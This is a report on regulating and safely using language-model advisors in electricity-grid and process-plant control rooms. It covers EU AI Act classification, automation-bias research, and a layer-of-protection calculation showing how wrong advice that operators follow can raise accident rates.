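| Warns a grid control centre of a likely outage, so that operators can switch loads | No | It is one precaution among several and only adds to the operator's options |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | It only enriches the operator's decision-making |
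| Forecasts grid imbalances, for instance at 15-minute intervals | No | It has no direct link to harm, although errors can affect grid stability |
| Translates in real time between a transport control centre and drivers | Yes | Staff need it to communicate, which contributes to safety |

The first and third examples describe almost the same tool but have opposite results. A live advisor resembles the first because it supports decisions about load and stability, but it also resembles the tool that warns of outages because it adds to the operator's options.

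The Commission leaves out the warning tool partly because a false warning doesn't create an outage. A false recommendation, however, can cause one if the operator follows it. The translation example also shows that AI can be a safety component even if it only passes words between people. On balance, a live advisor that a provider intends for grid emergencies is probably high-risk, while one intended only to cut operating costs probably isn't.

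Backup systems could change this result, because the European Commission tells assessors to consider whether a redundant system would prevent the harm. NERC's 15-minute test largely excludes redundancy, so a utility with good independent protection might have to treat its advisor as a BES Cyber Asset in North America but not as high-risk in Europe.

None of these examples is binding. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The drafts date from May 2026, before the EU added the paragraph on AI whose failure would endanger people, which makes it harder to exclude an advisor just because it only provides information. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance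 software company.

### The exemption for preparatory tasks

A provider can exempt a system that falls within Annex III if it meets any one of four conditions in Article 6(3). Two of them might help an advisor. The system may perform only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories, or it may only prepare for an assessment that someone else makes. (The other two cover AI that improves work a person has already finished, or that looks for patterns in past decisions.)

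The European Commission includes searching and indexing among its examples of preparatory tasks. A specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case is not preparatory, because it plays a decisive role in the decision. The procedure search tool's work is therefore preparatory, while the live advisor's is not. But the search tool is only preparing the operator's assessment when it quotes the section on emergency ratings. If it answers that this line can wait another hour, its output is no longer preparatory because it has made the assessment itself.

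A provider of a search tool should rely on the preparatory condition rather than the procedural one, because most search tools rank material by how useful it is, and the Commission doesn't consider that a narrow procedural task. The provider must also document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

The European Commission treats an advisor as a single system even if one module finds the procedure, another ranks the options and a third writes the recommendation. CAISO's Genie is built from separate agents in much this way, so an assessor in Europe would have to classify the combination rather than each agent separately.

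In its briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because AI that directly protects a grid does more than preparatory work, and AI that doesn't usually falls outside the category anyway. That seems right for all three advisors. The exemption is mainly a fallback for the search tool, in case it is found to fall within the category.

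| Advisor on the electricity grid | Is it a safety component? | Could the exemption apply? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure search tool | Usually not, because it only supplies information | Yes, if it finds and quotes documents | Not high-risk |
| Live advisor | Probably, if the provider intends it for emergencies or its failure would endanger people | No, because it makes specific recommendations | Probably high-risk for emergency use |
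| Command-drafting advisor | Probably, because an approved error acts directly on equipment | No | High-risk, unless the provider limits it to harmless commands |

### Who decides what an advisor is for?

The provider determines the intended purpose, so a vendor has a reason to write "for information only" in the manual. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. A utility that uses an information-only product as a live advisor can take on those duties this way, and so could one that connects a general-purpose chatbot to its alarms.

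The July amendments set out in more detail the help such a utility can expect from the original provider, which must supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But the European Parliament and Council kept an exception for providers that clearly specify that their system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Vendors are likely to put this restriction in their terms. The utility would then have to show, without the information it most needs, that the advisor meets the requirements.

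### When do the duties apply?

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

An advisor already on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model of system, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

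Whether the exception covers a language model advisor depends largely on what counts as a significant change of design. If a vendor replaces the model and the advisor starts recommending different breakers, the design has arguably changed. The vendor could reply that the product does the same job through the same screens. If regulators reject that argument, vendors will have a reason to keep an old model in service, which makes the advice more stable but delays improvements.

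### What would a high-risk classification require?

The provider of a high-risk advisor must manage the advisor's risks throughout its life, control the quality of any training data, write technical documentation, and build in automatic logging. The provider must also design the advisor to be appropriately accurate and to allow effective human oversight, state its level of accuracy in the instructions, and monitor its performance after the sale. The utility must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the advisor, and keep its logs for at least six months.

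These duties address the quality of advice more directly than NERC's security rules or IEC 62443 do. But the Act doesn't specify what accuracy is appropriate for advice about breakers. A provider could declare 97 per cent accuracy on its own set of questions, and a utility would learn little from that about how the advisor performs in emergencies.

No independent body has to check the declaration either, because the provider of an infrastructure system under Annex III assesses its own compliance. The European Parliament and Council listed the types of AI that outside assessors can apply to examine, and the only Annex III uses on the list were biometric.

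Two other EU laws cover the advisor's cybersecurity. One is the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers of hardware and software to design their products securely and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Its main requirements start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's. A high-risk advisor that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. An advisor that runs entirely in a vendor's cloud is usually a service, not a product, so the Cyber Resilience Act may not apply.

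The NIS2 Directive applies to companies that run essential services. It requires a utility to manage its cyber risks, including those from its suppliers, and to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Every designated critical entity is automatically subject to NIS2. On the Commission's reading, therefore, any utility whose grid advisor is high-risk already has these duties, including managing cyber risks from the advisor's vendor.

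Both laws would help against an attacker who altered the advisor's manuals, but neither requires anyone to test whether the unaltered advisor recommends the right breaker. If a provider successfully argues that its live advisor is not a safety component, the AI Act's accuracy requirement does not apply, and the utility has to write its own accuracy requirement into the contract.

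## Does human review make unreliable advice acceptable?

Human review makes unreliable advice safer, but a plant or utility can't assume it makes the advice safe enough. In experiments, people have followed wrong advice anywhere from one time in five to four times in five. Yet most of the frameworks discussed so far permit an advisor largely because a person makes the final decision, and none of them specifies how often that person must catch a mistake.

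Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without checking it enough. Psychologists distinguish commission errors, in which someone follows wrong advice, from omission errors, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Commission errors are the bigger worry with a live advisor, because the operator already has alarms to flag problems.

### Experiments in simulated control rooms

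Some of the most relevant experiments use a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system runs itself until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor, and an automated aid then names the fault. Participants can check the diagnosis by opening two to four readings, each visible for ten seconds. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two such experiments, in which 21 per cent of participants in one and 75 per cent in the other acted on a wrong diagnosis. Most of them hadn't opened all the readings needed to check it. Among participants who had, only a minority made the mistake.

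Manzey and colleagues compared three aids with manual work in a test on 56 engineering students. The first aid only gave a diagnosis. The second also listed what to do, like a live advisor. The third and most automated aid carried out the actions once the student confirmed them, like a command-drafting advisor. The aids improved performance and reduced workload, but automation bias appeared with all three. Students who had used the most automated aid also had trouble returning to manual work when the aid failed.

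In a further experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that some participants looked at readings that contradicted the aid and dismissed them or didn't take them in. A record that an operator opened the right screen is therefore weak evidence that they checked the advice.

Correct advice helps operators with some things but not others. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant, about half of them with AI recommendations. Those with the AI responded faster, followed the procedures more accurately and had fewer alarms. But they were no more successful at recovering the plant, and they scored lower on situation awareness, meaning their understanding of what the plant was doing. (The abstract reports that awareness increased, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's results.)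 The experiment treated the AI's suggestions as correct, so it didn't test how people would respond to bad ones.

Professional operators may be harder to mislead than students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear crews on realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and their performance did not show the expected loss when the automation failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment wasn't a proper test of that prediction. The crews were also using automation to carry out procedures, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether they would reject a wrong recommendation.

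*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on explainable AI, supports the case for professional reviewers. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine did too, but they found much weaker evidence of bias than the other six.

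Wrong advice can mislead even experts, though. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. A good advisor would likewise win an operator's trust by being right many times before its first serious mistake.

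### People advised by language models

Most of the evidence on language models comes from studies of doctors. Diagnosing a patient from a written case is a reasonable stand-in for diagnosing a fault from alarms, although a written case is static and a fault can get worse while the operator diagnoses it.

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. All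 the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and use of the recommendations was voluntary. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some radiologists worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

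| Format of the advice | Change in accuracy compared with no advice | How often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points, not statistically significant | 25 to 31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | +2.5 points, not statistically significant | 63 to 80% for the top diagnosis |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

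The advice with step-by-step reasoning therefore helped, even though the model was wrong in a fifth of the cases. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors find the model's errors. Their figures for wrong diagnoses don't support this well, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only an answer. Some radiologists would have made the same mistake without the model, so the last column overstates the model's influence.

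People can also fail to use good advice. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without scored 74, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that people under-rely on AI more often than they over-rely on it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that found no sign in doctors' notes that they were copying the chatbot's assessments.

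These results are some evidence that operators won't follow everything an advisor recommends, but they don't show that operators will reject the bad recommendations. A doctor who ignores half of a model's advice at random loses half of its benefit and still makes half of the mistakes it could cause.

### Time pressure, explanations and loss of skill

People check less when checking takes more effort. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This is a problem for the live advisor, because its advice takes more work to check than a quotation from a manual.

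Time pressure makes human review less reliable. Older nuclear research suggests that control room staff have a 90 per cent chance of diagnosing a problem correctly if they have 10 minutes, and a 99 per cent chance if they have 40. An operator with 15 minutes to relieve an overloaded line is near the lower end of that range, even before spending any time checking the advisor.

Explanations don't reliably help reviewers catch bad advice. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses used an algorithm, not a language model, that predicted medical emergencies. More accurate predictions improved their judgements by 50 to 60 per cent, while the most inaccurate ones made their judgements more than 100 per cent worse. Notes on the patient's data made little difference, even when they didn't support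 the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar that overwhelmed everything else on the screen.

Showing the AI's confidence looks more promising. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants who saw confidence levels relied on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Questions asking them to reflect on the advice worked less well, because participants still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. But a confidence display helps only if the confidence is accurate, which is hard to ensure with a language model.

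Operators may also get worse at checking over the years. Bainbridge (1983) observed that manual skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after a long time monitoring an automatic process. That operator might then have to take over when the process is behaving strangely. Bainbridge was writing about manual control, but diagnosis probably needs practice too.

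Mica Endsley, who studies situation awareness, made a related argument at an NRC workshop in September 2025. In the slide *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, Endsley argued that people can't effectively make up for an AI's limits when they are out of the loop. Endsley also described AI as "still not that intelligent", which is a weaker objection now than it was then. The point about people doesn't depend on that objection. Better advice could even make the problem worse, because an operator who hardly ever sees a mistake has less reason to look for one. Endsley is nonetheless "very positive" about AI, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*.

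### How process safety counts an operator

Process engineers can quantify the protection that human review provides by using layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They estimate how often a fault occurs, then multiply that frequency by the probability that each independent protection fails. IEC (2016) describes LOPA in an informative annex to IEC 61511, the process industry's functional safety standard, so a plant can use another method.

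One of those protections can be an operator who responds to an alarm, which is a credited operator action like those in a nuclear station's safety analysis. The operator's usual failure probability is 0.1, which reduces the risk by a factor of 10. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, says that a plant claiming a larger reduction must treat the alarm and the operator as part of a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511.

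The plant has to earn the 0.1. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, set out the conditions:

- No single failure may disable both the operator's response and another protection. If an operator's mistake caused the problem, the analysis can't count on the same operator to fix it.
- The operator must have enough time. The time allowed should usually be at most half of what the process takes to reach the accident, and more than five minutes even if the operator can do everything from the control room.
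- The plant must write a troubleshooting guide for the alarm, train everyone who might have to respond, test them in drills and audit the results.
- The fault must be a known one. If the operator would have to diagnose something new, the response can't count at all.

An operator would most want a language model's help with a new fault that no procedure covers. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) gives no credit for that help, because it credits an operator's response only when the fault is known.

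Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, calls taking credit for operators' responses to alarms relatively common and questions whether plants do enough to ensure a 90 per cent chance of success. Drills can provide evidence of that success rate. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at three companies, covering 12 different alarm responses, in which every operator responded correctly and in time. By the formula used earlier for safety integrity levels, 98 successes would put the failure probability below about 0.03 with 95 per cent confidence. But no single response had more than 12 drills, and it takes 29 without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a response's failure probability is below 0.1. The drills also didn't test whether operators would notice an alarm, because someone handed them a card telling them about it.

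### What an advisor does to the accident rate

All the numbers in this example are assumed. A fault raises the pressure in a vessel 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten, and a relief valve fails one time in 100. An accident happens only if both fail:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years

The plant then gives the operator a live advisor. It is wrong about 5 per cent of these faults, and the operator follows the wrong advice in 80 per cent of those cases. Wrong advice therefore defeats the response 4 per cent of the time. In the remaining 96 per cent, the operator still fails one time in ten:

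0.05 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.136

Accidents rise by 36 per cent, even though the advisor is right 95 per cent of the time and a person makes every decision.

This assumes that good advice never helps, so it understates the advisor's benefit. Suppose good advice also halves the probability of the operator's other errors, from 0.1 to 0.05. The failure probability is then 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.088, and accidents fall by 12 per cent. If the operator also checks more carefully and follows only 30 per cent of the wrong advice, accidents fall by 36 per cent instead.

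| Assumed case | Operator's failure probability | One accident in about | Change in accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 0.100 | 10,000 years | – |
| 80% of wrong advice followed, no other effect | 0.136 | 7,400 years | +36% |
| 80% followed, other errors halved | 0.088 | 11,400 years | −12% |
| 30% followed, other errors halved | 0.064 | 15,600 years | −36% |

Let *w* be the share of faults in which the operator follows wrong advice. If good advice halves the other errors, the advisor makes no difference overall when

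*w* + (1 − *w*) × 0.05 = 0.1, which gives *w* ≈ 0.053

The plant breaks even when the operator follows wrong advice in about 5.3 per cent of faults. The advisor can therefore be wrong up to 6.6 per cent of the time if the operator follows 80 per cent of its wrong advice, or up to 17.5 per cent if the operator follows only 30 per cent. A plant can gain as much from better checking as from a much better model.

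The break-even point also depends on how good the operator is without help. It drops from 5.3 to about 0.5 per cent for an operator who fails only one time in 100 unaided, so an advisor that helps a struggling crew could make an excellent crew perform worse.

This calculation must use the advisor's error rate on this particular fault. Its average accuracy on routine questions is a poor guide to that rate. The calculation also assumes that the relief valve works equally well whatever the operator does. If the operator follows wrong advice to add heat, the pressure may rise faster than the valve can relieve it.

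### A protection that changes without anyone reclassifying it

The advisor has changed a number in the plant's safety analysis, but if its use is optional, none of the frameworks clearly classifies it as part of the protection. HSE describes an alarm function as the sensors, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses to respond, which does not include an advisor on a separate screen. The owner can truthfully say that the analysis relies on the operator, not the advisor, but the operator's 0.1 figure came from drills or estimates that did not include an advisor.

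LOPA gives the owner little reason to recalculate the operator's failure probability. Under the method that Bridges and colleagues use, a response with a failure probability above 0.1 gets no credit. At 0.136, the analysis would count only the relief valve. The calculated accident rate would rise from one in 10,000 years to one in 1,000, and the owner would probably have to pay for another protection. If the advisor instead lowered the operator's failure probability to 0.088, the analysis would still use 0.1, so the owner would get no credit for the improvement.

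An advisor that is right 95 per cent of the time may not be as safe as a written procedure that is 95 per cent accurate. A mistake in a printed procedure stays on the same page until someone finds it, perhaps in a drill, but an advisor can answer correctly in a drill and still be wrong in an emergency. An owner who treats the advisor as another form of written procedure could overlook this difference and conclude that a 5 per cent error rate is acceptable, based on the table of human factors that Bridges and colleagues adapted from an NRC method. In that table, a procedure that is 95 per cent accurate counts as good and doesn't raise the error rate, while one that is 75 per cent accurate or less multiplies it by 20.

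Lack of independence also weakens human review. If a failed pressure sensor causes the fault and the advisor reads the same sensor, one failure both starts the event and corrupts the advice. Two people who consult the same advisor aren't independent checks on each other. If bad advice caused the upset, it makes little sense to count on a response that uses the same advisor, for the same reason that layer of protection analysis (LOPA) doesn't count on the operator who made the original mistake.

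### Making the check work

Training is the usual answer, but operators probably need to practise with advice that is wrong, not only with an advisor that crashes or stays silent. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience an aid that missed faults. Those participants later made fewer omission errors but were just as likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues report that people checked diagnoses more carefully if they had seen the aid fail before. A general course on AI is no substitute, as the Pakistani doctors showed, and neither is a grid operator's NERC certification, which doesn't test whether the operator can spot a bad recommendation.

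These errors happen mainly because people don't check the advice, so a second, independent source of information helps. Checking it has to be quick, or operators will skip it in an emergency. Suppose a check catches three quarters of the wrong advice that the operator in the example would otherwise follow. The operator then follows wrong advice in 1 per cent of faults instead of 4, and if good advice still halves the other errors, accidents fall by about 40 per cent. Where possible, a program that automatically rejects dangerous commands, like the power-flow check on switching sequences, is better still because nobody has to remember to use it.

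Designers can also show the evidence before the advice. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a screen that offers several possible diagnoses rather than one confirmed answer. It shows the readings behind each diagnosis, whether the plant meets the conditions for starting the matching procedure, whether a sensor may be faulty and how long the operator has before the reactor trips. These are the right things to show, but the paper reports no test of the design with operators. The radiologists who saw a ranked list of diagnoses were the most likely to adopt a wrong one, so listing several diagnoses may not be enough by itself. The screen also puts the top diagnosis in a yellow panel, which could dominate the display much as the red bar did at Ohio State.

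A stricter version is to ask operators for their own diagnosis before they see the advisor's. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) uses this order to measure automation bias. Participants assess 20 tissue slides alone and then again with AI, and the researchers count the correct answers that become wrong after bad advice. A plant could use the same method in a simulator to separate the mistakes its advisor causes from those operators would make anyway. Asking for a diagnosis first takes time, so it suits slower decisions better than emergencies.

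More transparency may not help with an advisor that drafts commands. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* that showing operators what the automation was doing helped when it controlled individual components, but they couldn't repeat the result with automation that took over the steps of a procedure.

To get a number for the safety analysis, which none of these measures provides, the owner has to treat a new advisor as a change to every credited action it could affect, and test operators and advisor together. Endsley and the Ohio State researchers both recommend joint testing, and the Ohio State researchers add that the tests should include good, mediocre and poor AI performance. The simulator trials in the NRC's human factors guide would suit this well. A process plant could start by adding an advisor to its ordinary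 alarm drills and making the advice wrong in some of them. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes a procedure-support agent for nuclear control rooms with human reliability analysis built into its design.

Until a plant has such results, it can keep the advisor's own recommendations out of credited actions. When one of those alarms sounds, the software would show only the approved troubleshooting guide, word for word. Many plants already put these guides one click away in the control system, which doesn't require a language model.
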